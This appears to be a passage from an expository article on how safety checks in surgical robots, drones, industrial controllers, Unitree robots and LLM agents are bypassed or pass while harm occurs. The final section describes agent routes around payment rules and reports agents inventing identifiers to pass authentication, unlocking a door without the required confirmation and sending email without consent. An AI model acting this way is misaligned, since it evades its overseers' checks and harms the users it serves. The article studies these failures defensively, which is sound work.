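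Alemzadeh and colleagues also built a detector that predicts where a command will move the arm. It runs a simplified model of the robot's mechanics, covering three of each arm's seven joints, and raises an alarm if the predicted movement is too abrupt. They set the alarm thresholds using 600 fault-free runs. The detector's accuracy averaged 90 percent over 1,925 simulated runs with altered inputs from the surgeon and 1,361 with altered motor commands.

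| What the attack altered | Detector | Accuracy | Dangerous cases detected | False alarms in harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's inputs | Mechanical model | 88.0% | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| Surgeon's inputs | Robot's own checks | 84.6% | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Motor commands | Mechanical model | 92.0% | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| Motor commands | Robot's own checks | 90.7% | 81.0% | 4.6% |

The new detector's 90 percent figure is only slightly better than the robot's own checks, which averaged almost 88 percent. Its main advantage was catching many more of the dangerous cases, and catching them before the arm moved, while the robot's checks usually reacted after a jump had already happened. But it also raised false alarms in about one harmless case in eight, which would be hard to accept in an operating room if each alarm stopped the robot.

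If the detector ran in the control software, malware could again change commands after the detector had approved them. Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend placing it just before the motors, where an attacker would have to compromise the hardware controllers to do this. The processor on RAVEN II's interface board may be too weak to run the model, so they suggest using separate, trusted hardware.

### Commands that go around a monitor

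On a drone, the same question arises about the path between the radio and the flight-control software. Many drones take commands from a ground station in a protocol called MAVLink. It defines the format of each message but does little to stop a correctly formatted command that is dangerous at that moment, such as an order to open the parachute while the drone is climbing. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) introduced DATUM, a monitor for this problem. Engineers write rules for which messages may follow which and what values they may contain, and a proxy between the ground station and the autopilot checks each message against those rules.

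DATUM covers an attacker who controls the ground station, but an attacker may also get in through the drone's network drivers, computer-vision programs and other unverified code. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, explain that an attacker with full control of the drone's operating system could bypass DATUM and send incoming packets straight to the flight-control software. DATUM would still correctly judge every message it received. The missing condition is complete mediation, which requires every command to pass through DATUM before it reaches the flight-control software.

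HACMS, a US military research program, isolated a drone's software components from one another so that a compromised driver could not take over the autopilot, but it did not stop harmful commands that were correctly formatted. Amorim and colleagues combined this isolation with DATUM's message checks. They used the seL4 kernel to put the network software and the flight-control software in separate partitions that communicate only through shared memory, with DATUM checking the messages between them. An attacker who takes over the network software can write a forged message to the shared memory, but the message still has to pass DATUM.

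They tested the design in simulation with ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source autopilots. Isolation added more delay than monitoring. For PX4, the average message delay rose from 1.0 to 6.7 milliseconds with isolation and to 6.9 when they added DATUM. For ArduPilot, it rose from 3.4 to 3.8 and then to 4.1 milliseconds. The drone remained controllable throughout.

DATUM detected all three types of harmful command that the team sent it, but the team reports no experiment in which it took over the network software and tried to get a command around the monitor. The claim that such a bypass is impossible rests on seL4's proofs and on the file that defines which partition can access which memory. A mistake in that file could reopen the route without contradicting any theorem about the kernel. The design also assumes that the attacker has not compromised the flight-control software. Although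 DATUM can reject a bad message, it cannot replace a missing one, so an attacker in the network partition, through which all commands arrive, could withhold an order to return home.

Platum, a successor to DATUM, appeared in April 2026. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cuts total message delay from DATUM's 57 microseconds or so to about 13. The DATUM figure matches the one published in 2025, which was measured on a different computer, so some of the gain may be due to the hardware. Platum still sits on the link to the ground station, so compromised code on the drone could bypass it just as it could bypass DATUM.

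### Functions from the wrong flight mode

An attacker who takes over the flight-control software doesn't need to send it a message. Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) studied this case in *RVDebloater*. ArduPilot's firmware for multi-rotor drones contains 22,653 functions. On many small devices, all of them share one area of memory, so a programming flaw that lets an attacker redirect the program may give access to any of them.

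One of these functions disarms the motors as part of Turtle mode, which flips a drone upright after it has landed upside down. If the function runs during flight, the motors stop and the drone falls. In normal operation only Turtle mode calls it, because of how the code is arranged, but nothing in the firmware enforces this. So this is a weaker example of a passed check than RAVEN II, whose software compared each command with a limit.

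Salehi and Pattabiraman planted a memory flaw in the firmware, modeled on real ones, and used it to call functions from the wrong mode. In simulation they disarmed a drone's motors mid-mission, and in another attack they used a different function to stop the motors. They also disarmed a real ground rover, which halted abruptly. Because they planted the flaw themselves, the tests show how much damage such a flaw would allow, but not that current ArduPilot firmware contains one.

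RVDebloater adds the missing condition. For each flight mode m there is a set F(m) of functions the mode needs, and the firmware may call a function f only if

f ∈ F(current mode)

The tool rewrites the firmware so that a monitor checks returns and indirect calls, whose destinations the program computes while running, before they happen. If the destination is not in the current set, the monitor switches the vehicle to a fail-safe mode, which can land it or return it to its starting point. This stopped all three attacks.

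The dynamic method builds the sets by recording which functions run during practice missions, and on average it blocked 85 percent of the firmware's functions. The static method builds them by analyzing the code and keeping every function that a mode might reach, and it blocked 41 percent. In ArduPilot's automatic flight mode for multi-rotor drones, the dynamic method leaves 2,869 functions available and the static method leaves 13,520.

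The dynamic method is stricter, but it can block a function that the vehicle needs only in an unusual situation. In the tests, the sets were complete after ten practice missions, and no later mission failed. But the missions were mostly ordinary routes, such as lines, circles and polygons, and a missing function would matter most in a rare emergency. The 85 percent figure counts functions and does not measure how many dangerous routes are blocked. If one of the remaining functions can stop the motors in flight, the attacker can still use it. RVDebloater increased processor time by 3.9 percent on two real vehicles and made the firmware about 4 percent larger.

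### Attacks on the safety controller and the gateway

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, work separately from the equipment that runs the chemical process and shut the process down if measurements such as pressure leave a safe range. Each controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on the result, so one faulty processor cannot disable the protection.

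The attackers gained access to an engineering workstation that could load programs into the safety controllers, and used it to install their own code. Voting among a controller's three processors protects against a hardware fault, but not if all three receive the same malicious program. Each controller also had a physical key switch that restricted reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the "program" position.

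The Triton attack was discovered because some of the controllers shut the plant down. FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported that this happened after the program failed a comparison between the redundant processors. FireEye judged that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage. Triton is evidence that attackers can rewrite a safety check in a working plant, though these attackers did not push the process into a dangerous state.

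Requiring the safety controller to accept a new program only during authorized work would have covered this route. The key switch was meant to ensure that, as long as staff returned it to the "run" position. In Murray and van Oorschot's terms, the expectation that staff would do so was an environmental assumption, and it was false at that plant.

Newer designs for protecting industrial controllers still depend on assumptions of this kind. Amorim, Kann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation*, cite a 2014 attack that damaged a steel mill's blast furnace by violating its shutdown procedure. They propose a checker that allows only sequences of commands that engineers have proved safe. They demonstrate it on a model factory with a nine-bay storage rack. Without the checker, a compromised controller can order the machinery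 to store an item when the rack is full, making it collide with another item. The checker detects that the order breaks the protocol and triggers a fail-safe instead.

Under this threat model, the attacker can send any command from any controller, which is a generous assumption, but cannot compromise the operating system, the hardware drivers or the checker. The Triton attackers targeted the component that did the checking, so a plant that installed such a checker would need separate protection for the workstation that updates it.

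In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek got into a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system over the cellular network. The system's main processor could not send messages to the brakes, transmission or steering. A second chip in the system was connected to the network those parts used, but it accepted new software without checking that the software came from the manufacturer. Miller and Valasek replaced the chip's software and could then send driving commands from anywhere with a cellular connection.

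Researchers cut a car's transmission while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and disabled its brakes at low speed. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was moving slowly in reverse, but a year later they overcame that limit with a laptop plugged into the car. The separation between the entertainment and driving systems depended on a second chip running its original software, but the chip did not require software to be signed by the manufacturer. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the cellular carrier blocked the connection the researchers had used.

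### Unitree's robots and where things stand

Recent disclosures about commercial robots mostly concern a simpler problem, an interface that lets strangers control the machine. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells four-legged and humanoid robots. In September 2025, IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported that attackers could take complete control of several models through the Bluetooth interface used to set up Wi-Fi. The researchers who found the flaw warned that an infected robot could infect others within range.

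*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, February 2026) described two more routes on the Go2, a robot dog. One used DDS, the messaging system the robot's programs use to exchange data and commands. On the V1.1.7 firmware, an attacker who could send DDS messages to the robot could run programs on it with full privileges, without logging in. The other route used altered copies of the ready-made actions stored in the robot's phone app. Both routes led to a program on the robot named actuator_manager.

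Unitree told Laflamme that it had released patches in firmware V1.1.13. It will probably leave the DDS route open in the EDU version, however, because buyers want to program that robot themselves. This is a reasonable choice, but it means that safety can't depend on keeping commands out and would have to come from a limit between the programming interface and the motors. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw in the Go2, affecting versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, with no known attacks.

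In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed two ways for an attacker to take full control of the Locomotion PC, the computer that runs the G1 EDU humanoid's movement. One started from the local network. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes it partly to a network connection that required no authentication. The other started over Bluetooth, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classifies it as missing authentication for a critical function.

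There is no sign that Unitree had declared a movement safety check covering any of these interfaces. The disclosures therefore show that control was exposed to attackers, not that a safety check passed while the robot did something dangerous. They also demonstrate control only of the robot's computers, whereas RAVEN II's jumps were measured movements.

Some access checks did pass, though. The Bluetooth route to the G1 needed a secret key belonging to that particular robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that Unitree's cloud service would supply the key to anyone with a valid Unitree account. The service checked

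valid(account)

but it also needed to check

owns(account, robot)

before handing over the key. Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, which broke the route as Laflamme had demonstrated it. An attacker who already had the key could still have used the remaining flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), firmware 1.5.5.0, released on September 1, reportedly blocks the whole chain, but Laflamme has not tested it.

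Unitree's firmware updates had a similar weakness. The company encrypts them, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that an attacker can obtain the key material, alter an update and have the robot accept it. The flaw appeared to affect every Unitree product on sale in late February 2026. Encryption with a key that outsiders can obtain does not establish who made an update, but a signature that only Unitree could produce would.

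Each of Shark's robot vacuums had a valid digital certificate for connecting to the company's cloud service, but the service did not restrict the certificate to its own machine. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher found anyone with a certificate taken from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same region. Shark fixed this in July 2026. On the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. INCIBE's advisory listed no fix as of early December.

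A database that the Robotic Hacking Community launched on December 2, 2026 suggests that these cases are fairly typical of publicly disclosed flaws. It has 255 records specific to robots. In 167 of them an attacker could use the flaw over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but nobody has demonstrated most of those effects on a real machine.

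## Can an attacker cause harm using only commands that every check accepts?

Most of the attacks on robots described so far bypassed or replaced a check. An attacker does not need to do either if the condition the check enforces is too weak, because the robot can then do harm while every command passes.

Suppose a robot drives toward a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². At speed v, with braking a, the distance it needs to stop is

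v² / (2a)

which here is 0.5 m. A safety check makes the robot brake when its clearance d, the distance to the nearest obstacle, falls below 0.3 m. At 0.4 m the check passes, but the robot can no longer avoid the wall. Even if it braked fully from that point, it would hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s. In fact it keeps going until 0.3 m, and hits at about 0.63 m/s.

The check correctly reported that d was at least 0.3 m. To prevent the collision it needed a condition that depends on speed:

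d ≥ v² / (2a)

A robot that satisfies this condition can always keep satisfying it by braking fully, because the clearance and the stopping distance then shrink at the same rate until the robot stops. Control engineers call a set of states control invariant if a robot that starts anywhere in the set can stay in it forever using only the forces its motors and brakes can produce. The set of states at least 0.3 m from any obstacle is not control invariant. According to *SafeSpace* (2026), safe sets taken directly from a problem's requirements usually aren't. An attacker who can only choose the robot's next destination may therefore be able to bring it into a state that the check accepts but from which a collision is unavoidable.

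### How a safety filter works

Robots with arms and legs need something more flexible than an emergency brake. A safety filter sits between the software that plans a motion and the motors, and alters the planned motion when it would break a safety condition. Many filters do this by solving a small optimization problem at every control step, which Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, write in a common form:

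minimize ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to φ̇ ≤ −D and u ∈ U

u_ref is the planned motion, u is the motion the filter sends to the motors, and U is the set of motions the motors can produce. The safety index φ is a number computed from the robot's state. It is zero or negative when the robot is safe and positive when it is not, and φ̇ is its rate of change. D is the escape rate, the minimum speed at which the index must fall. Of the motions that meet the condition, the filter selects the one closest to the plan, so it changes nothing if the plan already meets the condition.

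Filters differ mainly in how they set D. The Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) keeps D constant once the index φ is positive. The Sublevel Safe Set algorithm (SSS) makes D proportional to φ, so a worse violation requires a faster return to safety. Filters based on control barrier functions (CBFs) use the same proportional rule but also apply it while the robot is safe, which limits how fast it can approach the boundary.

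The simplest index for collisions is the required clearance minus the actual clearance, d_min − d. If the filter controls acceleration, the index also needs a term for speed, for example

φ = d_min − d + k·v

where v is the speed of approach and k is a constant. Bao and colleagues point out that lowering this index does not require the clearance to grow. The filter can lower it by slowing the robot while the robot keeps getting closer.

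The driving robot shows how this goes wrong. Let d_min be 0.3 m and k be 2 seconds, and suppose an obstacle comes into view 0.8 m ahead while the robot is moving at 1 m/s. With braking b, the index changes at the rate v − 2b, so the filter requires

b ≥ (v + D) / 2

The robot plans to keep going, so the filter brakes no harder than its condition requires. If D is 0.2 m/s, the robot starts by braking at 0.6 m/s², brakes more gently as it slows, and would need 1.28 m to stop. It satisfies the filter's condition at every moment until it hits the obstacle. If D is 1.5 m/s, the filter requires 1.25 m/s² of braking, which the robot cannot produce, so the problem has no solution. The filter prevents the collision only if D is between about 0.64 and 1 m/s. If the obstacle comes into view at 0.6 m, no constant D prevents the collision, although full braking would stop the robot in 0.5 m.

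Bao and colleagues express the upper limit as a feasibility margin:

γ = C − D − L

C is the control authority, the most the motors can lower the index per second, and L is how fast the index would rise if they did nothing. In the example, C is 2 and L is 1, so the margin is 1 − D. A negative margin means no available motion satisfies the condition. With several obstacles, there may be no motion that satisfies all the conditions at once, even if each has a positive margin. For instance, moving the elbow away from one shelf may push the hand into another.

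Some filters handle unsolvable problems by relaxing the condition to φ̇ ≤ −D + s, where s is a slack variable that the optimization penalizes. A solution then always exists, but it may permit a collision. The projected version of SSA first finds the smallest relaxation that makes the problem solvable, then finds the motion closest to the plan. In the example with D at 1.5 m/s, this would produce nearly full braking and stop the robot in about 0.51 m. With many obstacles around an arm, even the smallest relaxation may still permit a collision.

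Another option is to replace a rejected motion with a default one, but the default has to be safe. In 2015 UCSD PL, a programming-languages group at the University of California, San Diego, flew a quadcopter with a monitor that they had proved would keep it within set bounds whatever the pilot did. The pilot pushed against the left boundary and gave full throttle. The monitor substituted zero vertical acceleration, which should have made the quadcopter hover, but the quadcopter dropped and crashed. The team had forgotten to measure how throttle related to acceleration on that machine, and the relationship taken from the simulator gave far too little thrust. The fault was a false assumption in the model, not a weak condition, but the pilot exposed it with ordinary stick movements.

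### A legitimate request that ends in a collision

Bao and colleagues studied whether an ordinary user could exploit these limits in a humanoid robot. In one of their scenarios, a visitor asks a hospital robot that is delivering medication to fetch a glass of water as well. The robot's scheduler inserts the errand into the delivery. The robot fetches the water, resumes the delivery and collides with something. The visitor does not break into the robot, forge a sensor reading or alter the filter.

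They call this a goal insertion attack. An inserted goal counts as an attack only if it meets three conditions:

- The robot completes the original task when nobody inserts anything.
- The robot can reach the inserted goal.
- After reaching the inserted goal, the robot fails at the original task.

Failure means a collision or a deadlock, in which the robot gets stuck. The inserted goal only has to leave the robot's body in a position or motion from which the next movement fails. It does not have to be near an obstacle.

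The attacker in this threat model has no special access but knows which filter the robot uses, its settings, the positions of the obstacles, and the original task. Bao and colleagues argue that an attacker could buy the same model of robot, extract its software, and test possible requests in a simulator. Their tool, SIREN, automates the search through these requests.

The paper tested seven filters in a simulated environment with one obstacle and found a working attack against each: SSA, SSS, a CBF filter, a version of each with slack variables, and the projected version of SSA. The search chose the inserted goal and the obstacle's position together, so the experiment shows that attacks exist but not that a typical room allows one. The paper also reports that the arm cleared the obstacle by only 0.02 to 0.27 cm in the original tasks. If the unit is right, the arm nearly touched the obstacle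 even without an attack. The centimeters may be a mistake for meters, since the search favored obstacles well away from the original path.

In the most fully described attack on SSA, the robot has to move its right arm from below an obstacle to a point on its left. The attacker inserts a goal that first sends the arm to the right of the obstacle. On the next movement, the arm approaches the obstacle faster than the filter's escape rate can handle. SSA steers the arm away, but the arm's momentum carries it into the obstacle.

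Bao and colleagues then tried the attacks on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. To reduce the risk of damaging the $50,000 robot, they used only its upper body and a fixed obstacle, and tested each filter against one randomly chosen attack. All seven filters failed in the same way as in simulation. One scenario per filter is too few to estimate a success rate, but the results make it unlikely that the failures were artifacts of the simulator.

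The last experiment compared SIREN with random search. Each method had 125 simulated trials per scenario, which took about an hour on average.

| Search method | Scenarios with at least one attack | Attacks found | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 of 40 | 1,760 | 35.2% |
| Random, starting near obstacles | 40 of 40 | 1,751 | 35.0% |
| SIREN | 40 of 40 | 3,277 | 65.5% |
| SIREN, starting near obstacles | 38 of 40 | 3,006 | 60.1% |

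The paper's abstract credits SIREN with three times as many attacks as the baseline, but the results support only 1.86 times as many (3,277 against 1,760). The text also gives 35 scenarios, while the table gives 40. The percentages fit 40 scenarios of 125 trials each, or 5,000 trials in total.

Random search worked in more than a third of trials, so an attacker in these scenarios would hardly need a clever tool. But the researchers included a scenario only if they already knew of an attack that worked in it. They say they cannot estimate how often an arbitrary room and task would allow an attack, and that many scenarios do not. This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that an adversary can "always" steer the robot into a state where the filter has no solution. The experiments support only the weaker claim that such states exist for every filter tested and that ordinary requests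 can sometimes steer the robot into them.

The tests also left out the cameras and mapping software that a complete robot would use to locate obstacles, and errors in either could disrupt an attack. Robot makers do not yet include these filters in their humanoids by default.

The simplest defense is to stop users from inserting goals into tasks that the robot has already scheduled. An attacker would then have to guess what the robot will be asked to do next. This restriction would make the robot less efficient, because it could no longer pick up a nearby item on its way. Bao and colleagues also consider a monitor that halts the robot on contact, but an ordinary emergency stop can make a humanoid fall over.

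### Is this only a matter of tuning?

Choosing better settings for the filter can stop an attack. When Bao and colleagues raised SSA's escape rate in the case above, the attack stopped working, but when they raised it further, the attack worked again. The part of the arm nearest the obstacle changed during the movement, from the wrist to the elbow for instance, and at some points the nearest part could not escape as fast as the filter required. Only a narrow range of settings stopped that attack, and the range changes with the task, the obstacle and the inserted goal. The researchers suspect that sometimes no setting stops all the attacks.

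If no single value works in every situation, the form of the condition has to change. Raising the required clearance from 0.3 m to 0.5 m would protect the driving robot at 1 m/s, but at 2 m/s the robot needs 2 m to stop. A fixed clearance of 2 m would be safe at both speeds but would keep the robot out of most warehouse aisles. The condition d ≥ v²/(2a) avoids this problem because the required clearance depends on speed. Even where a better number would be enough, that number is part of the specification, so proving that the robot keeps a clearance of 0.3 m does not prove that 0.3 m is sufficient.

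A stronger reply from designers of safety filters is that their guarantee never covered these cases. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) gives the standard theorem. If a function is a valid control barrier function for the robot, any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies its condition will keep the robot in the safe set. The function is valid only if, at every state in the set, some motion within the motors' limits satisfies the condition. If no such motion exists at some state in a filter's safe set, the filter's function was not valid, so its failure there does not contradict the theorem.

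This is correct, but it requires finding a valid function for the particular robot, which the same paper describes as challenging under motor limits. Ideally, engineers would compute the largest control-invariant part of the safe set and keep the robot inside it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is difficult for nonlinear systems with limited inputs, and a humanoid is a nonlinear system with many joints.

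*Whole-Body Safe Control of Robotic Systems with Koopman Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses adversarial training to reshape the safety index so that a safe motion remains available within the motors' limits. The new safe set is smaller, which leaves the robot less freedom. For linear systems, *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact test of whether any input satisfies both the safety condition and the motors' limits at a given state. For a robot with a single input, the test also shows how much control authority remains. Such a test could reveal that a robot is running out of options, but a robot that passes at one moment may fail at the next.

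The attackers and the designers mostly agree here. Changliu Liu, who co-wrote SIREN, helped design SSA, SSS and the projected version of SSA, and SIREN calls for filters that look ahead and guarantee that a safe motion will remain available. If a manufacturer has established a valid function and a technician enters the wrong constant, that is a tuning error, but if nobody has established that the function is valid for the robot and its surroundings, the specification lacks a condition. An attacker can then look for states where the missing condition matters.

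### Settings that drones accept

Researchers found a similar weakness in drones several years earlier. Operators can change a drone's settings by radio during flight, and its control program is supposed to reject values outside a published range. In 2019, Kim, Kim and colleagues tested these checks in two control programs, ArduPilot and PX4, by changing settings on a simulated drone until it became unstable or left its route (*RVFUZZER*). Of the 89 bugs they reported, 63 were ordinary coding errors in which the program did not properly enforce its own range. The other 26 were specification gaps, because the published range itself included dangerous values.

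Some of these ranges were badly wrong. One PX4 setting accepted values from 0 to 1, and 90 percent of that range made the drone misbehave. For three others, almost the whole range did. Whether a value was dangerous also depended on other settings and on the wind. PX4 limits how fast the drone may tilt its nose up or down (pitch). With the other settings at their defaults, only 0.4 percent of the accepted values for this limit were dangerous, but the share rose to 88.1 percent when other settings took certain accepted values. ArduPilot's limit on how far the drone may lean was safe throughout its range in calm air, but 13 percent of the range was dangerous in strong wind.

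A range check compares one setting at a time with two fixed numbers, so it cannot express a condition such as "this value is safe only if that one is low and the wind is light". Making every range narrow enough for the worst combination would close the gap, but operators would lose settings they need in other conditions.

Someone who can send commands to a drone could just fly it elsewhere, but Kim and colleagues argue that changing a setting within the published range looks like an accident, and that a dishonest operator could claim to have followed the manual. The attack therefore appeals mainly to someone who wants to avoid blame.

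In *PGFUZZ*, Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021) turned the documentation of three drone control programs, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi, into 56 formulas in a logic that can express time limits. They then searched for commands, settings and weather that would violate the formulas. They found 156 previously unknown bugs, 106 of which the developers acknowledged. Overly broad permitted ranges caused 41 of the bugs, and 120 could be triggered by changing settings alone.

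A setting can be safe at both ends of its range but dangerous in between. One ArduPilot filter setting was safe at 0 and at 2.0, but at 0.0001 the drone became unstable and crashed. The search method in the 2019 study would have classified the whole range as safe, because it relied on the assumption that once a setting became dangerous, moving it further in the same direction would keep it dangerous. The older tool could have found 28 of the 156 bugs.

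They also found that ArduPilot would open a drone's parachute while the drone was climbing, which made it crash. The documentation listed four conditions for opening the parachute, and ArduPilot failed to enforce three of them properly. The written requirement was adequate, so this was a fault in the code and not a specification gap. *ConTest*, a later testing tool, found 253 bugs in how ArduPilot and PX4 check their settings, 58 of them previously unknown.

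Attackers can also exploit a weak check without sending any command. Choi, Kate and colleagues studied the checks that vehicles use to detect emergencies such as a crash, in *Cyber-Physical Inconsistency Vulnerability Identification for Safety Checks in Robotic Vehicles* (2020). Their attacker can only change the surroundings, for example by placing an obstacle or waiting for wind. In simulation, they compared each vehicle with a virtual twin that ignored obstacles and wind, and treated a large difference as a real accident. They tested four control programs on eight vehicles and found ten vulnerabilities. In five, the check missed an accident, and in the other five, it reported an emergency that had not happened.

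ArduPilot's rover program, for instance, reported this kind of crash only if the vehicle stayed below 0.3 m/s for two seconds while its motor was running. In a physical test, a rover hit a five-pound object head-on at about 3 m/s and kept pushing it. Because the rover was still moving, the check did not report a crash and the motor kept running. In another test, a one-second downward gust from a leaf blower caused a drone to falsely detect a loss of thrust. The drone boosted its motors after the gust had ended, and the researchers had added code to make it land at once.

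Choi and colleagues doubted that tuning would solve this. Requiring 20 seconds of evidence before declaring a crash might remove the false alarms, but the warning would come too late to prevent the damage.

### Stating how a vehicle really moves

Better conditions have to match the physics, and experts get this wrong too. Zhang, Cho and colleagues, in *RVSPEC* (2026), reexamined the 56 formulas behind the 2021 drone study and judged 29 of them inaccurate. One of these requires a landing drone to descend at 1.0 m/s above an altitude of 10 m, and another requires 0.5 m/s below it. Both match the documentation, but no drone can change speed instantly, and wind affects how fast it descends. Together, the two formulas produced 288 false alarms in an hour of testing.

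These formulas were too strict, whereas an attacker benefits from conditions that are too loose. But engineers who get hundreds of false alarms have a reason to loosen the condition, and they need to know by how much. Zhang and colleagues' tool, RVSpec, measures in simulation how factors such as wind and sensor noise affect a vehicle's movement. A language model then combines these measurements with the documentation to write formulas with suitable margins. False alarms from the landing formulas fell from 288 to 2.

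One of the researchers checked 488 of the generated formulas by hand and found 80.7 percent accurate, compared with 51.6 percent when a language model worked from the documentation alone. Across all the scenarios they tested, false alarms in an hour fell from 4,790 to 964. The looser formulas still detected all 156 bugs from the 2021 study, but those bugs cause large deviations, so an attacker might still be able to hide a smaller deviation within the new margins. The margins also depend on the simulator. In tests with a small quadcopter, the correlation between descent speeds during landing in simulated and real flights was only 0.147, compared with 0.390 among real flights.

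RVSpec also corrected a rule for self-driving cars that resembles the clearance check on the driving robot. The rule required the time until a collision to be longer than τ, the time the car needs to stop, and treated τ as a constant. In simulation, the stopping time averaged 2.00 seconds but ranged from 0.71 to 3.88, depending mostly on tire friction and the brakes. If engineers set τ to the average, a car that needs 3.88 seconds to stop could pass the check with too little time left to avoid a collision by braking.

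## Do the rules placed on AI agents cover every way an agent can act?

A language-model agent acts by requesting tool calls. A program around the model gives it a task and a list of tools, such as "send email" or "set the robot's speed". The model replies with the name of a tool and values for its parameters. A policy component checks this call against its rules and accepts or refuses it. The program runs accepted calls and returns the results to the model. After a refusal, the model usually receives the reason and can propose something else.

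The rules are mostly conditions on single calls, but the harm lies in what the calls bring about. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, and a manager must approve any payment over $500. The policy component enforces this perfectly on the payment tool. An attacker who can send the agent emails may still have several routes to the money:

- The agent makes ten payments of $400. Each one is under the limit, but nothing limits the total.
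- The agent finds the bank's access key in a file and contacts the bank from its command line, where the payment rule does not apply.
- On Monday an email leads the agent to store a false account number for a real supplier. On Friday it pays a genuine $450 invoice to that account.
- The agent asks another department's agent, which has a higher limit, to make the payment.

Only the command-line payment avoids the policy component altogether. On the other routes it examines calls and correctly accepts them.

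### What existing systems check

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behavior in agents. It compares seven systems on six concerns: the order of actions, memory and personal data, the safety of tool calls, credentials, interaction between agents, and adversarial attacks. Most of the systems address the order of actions and the safety of tool calls. Only Agent-C addresses credentials, and it does so partially.

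"Credentials" here refers only to whether an identifier the agent supplies, such as a customer number, is genuine, so the finding doesn't show that these systems leave passwords unprotected. The omission still matters, because a rule like "look up an account only after the customer has logged in" constrains the order of two calls but not whose customer number the agent enters in the second.

The survey's main evidence on this question comes from one study of two open-weight models doing customer-service tasks. A safety layer blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5 percent of tasks ended both safely and correctly. The agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication. According to Dantas and colleagues, the safety layer blocked those attempts too, and the agents kept inventing new identifiers until the task was stuck. The low figure can therefore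 come from unfinished tasks, so it does not mean that the other tasks ended in harm. The survey rates the certainty of this evidence as very low because nobody has replicated the figures. It proposes checking every identifier against a trusted list, which none of the reviewed systems does.

Rules about sequences of calls are better developed. Agent-C translates them into logic and restricts the model as it writes a call, so that it produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and task completion rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. A similar rule about the total could stop the ten $400 payments, but only if someone thinks to write it.

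### Skills that break their own rules

Many agents load "skills", packages of written instructions and scripts for jobs such as controlling a smart home. Some skills include safety rules in plain English. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary requests could lead an agent to break these rules.

They record each run as a graph of events, with links showing which event triggered another or passed data to it. Labels mark the events that handle outside data (tainted), access sensitive data (sens), ask the user for confirmation (ask), change something (exec) or use credentials (cred). A forbidden chain is then defined by the labels of its source, its sink and its gate. For the rule "confirm before acting", this is

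φ = ({tainted}, {exec}, {ask})

A run breaks the rule if a chain of linked events leads from a tainted event to an exec event with no event labeled "ask" in between. Because this definition isn't tied to a particular command, it covers a deletion by any command the agent finds, provided that the recording captures the event and labels it correctly.

A language model wrote the requests and varied them, for example by changing "delete" to "take care of" or adding "My wife already said yes." The researchers selected 402 of 13,433 skills in the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. They chose skills that had explicit safety rules, runnable code and the power to change something sensitive. Of these, 120 (29.9 percent) broke at least one of their own rules.

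That rate applies to skills chosen because they had rules to break, not to the whole marketplace. It may also be somewhat high because the researchers ran each request three times and merged the events into one graph, so a chain could in principle combine events from separate runs. They reported previously unknown violations in 26 deployed skills, and when they submitted the paper, maintainers or the platform had confirmed three.

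One smart-home skill required the agent to "always confirm with the user" before locking or unlocking a door. When asked to unlock the front door, the agent did so immediately, using a general-purpose command that controlled the lock without any check. The skill's script also had a protected command that asked for confirmation, but the script waited for keyboard input, which an agent's environment doesn't provide, and treated the missing answer as a yes.

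In the lock case, the written rule covered the request but the skill failed to enforce it, so the general-purpose command is a bypass rather than a specification gap. But Li and colleagues trace most of the violations they found to recurring defects in the specifications themselves, such as rules that are too narrow. A skill for managing remote computers required confirmation before adding a machine to its list but set no condition on removing one, changing file permissions or generating keys, so an agent can do all of those without breaking a rule. Combinations of permitted calls cause similar problems. If an agent gives an outside collaborator permission to edit a document and then publishes it, the collaborator can change what the public reads.

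Some rules depended on words that nobody had defined. A skill for Google Workspace required the agent to show a summary and ask for a "yes" before sending an email. In one run the simulated user did not say yes but replied, "I'm not going to generate that content," which reads as though the language model playing the user had refused the role. The agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had consented earlier by supplying the subject and text.

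Careful reading of the rules would not have caught all of this, since a separate language model rated every rule as well written in 46 of the 120 skills. The fuzzing derives its forbidden chains from the written rules, plus a few general ones for credentials, deletion and remote execution, so it will probably miss any other danger that a skill's author overlooked.

### What a protocol leaves undefined

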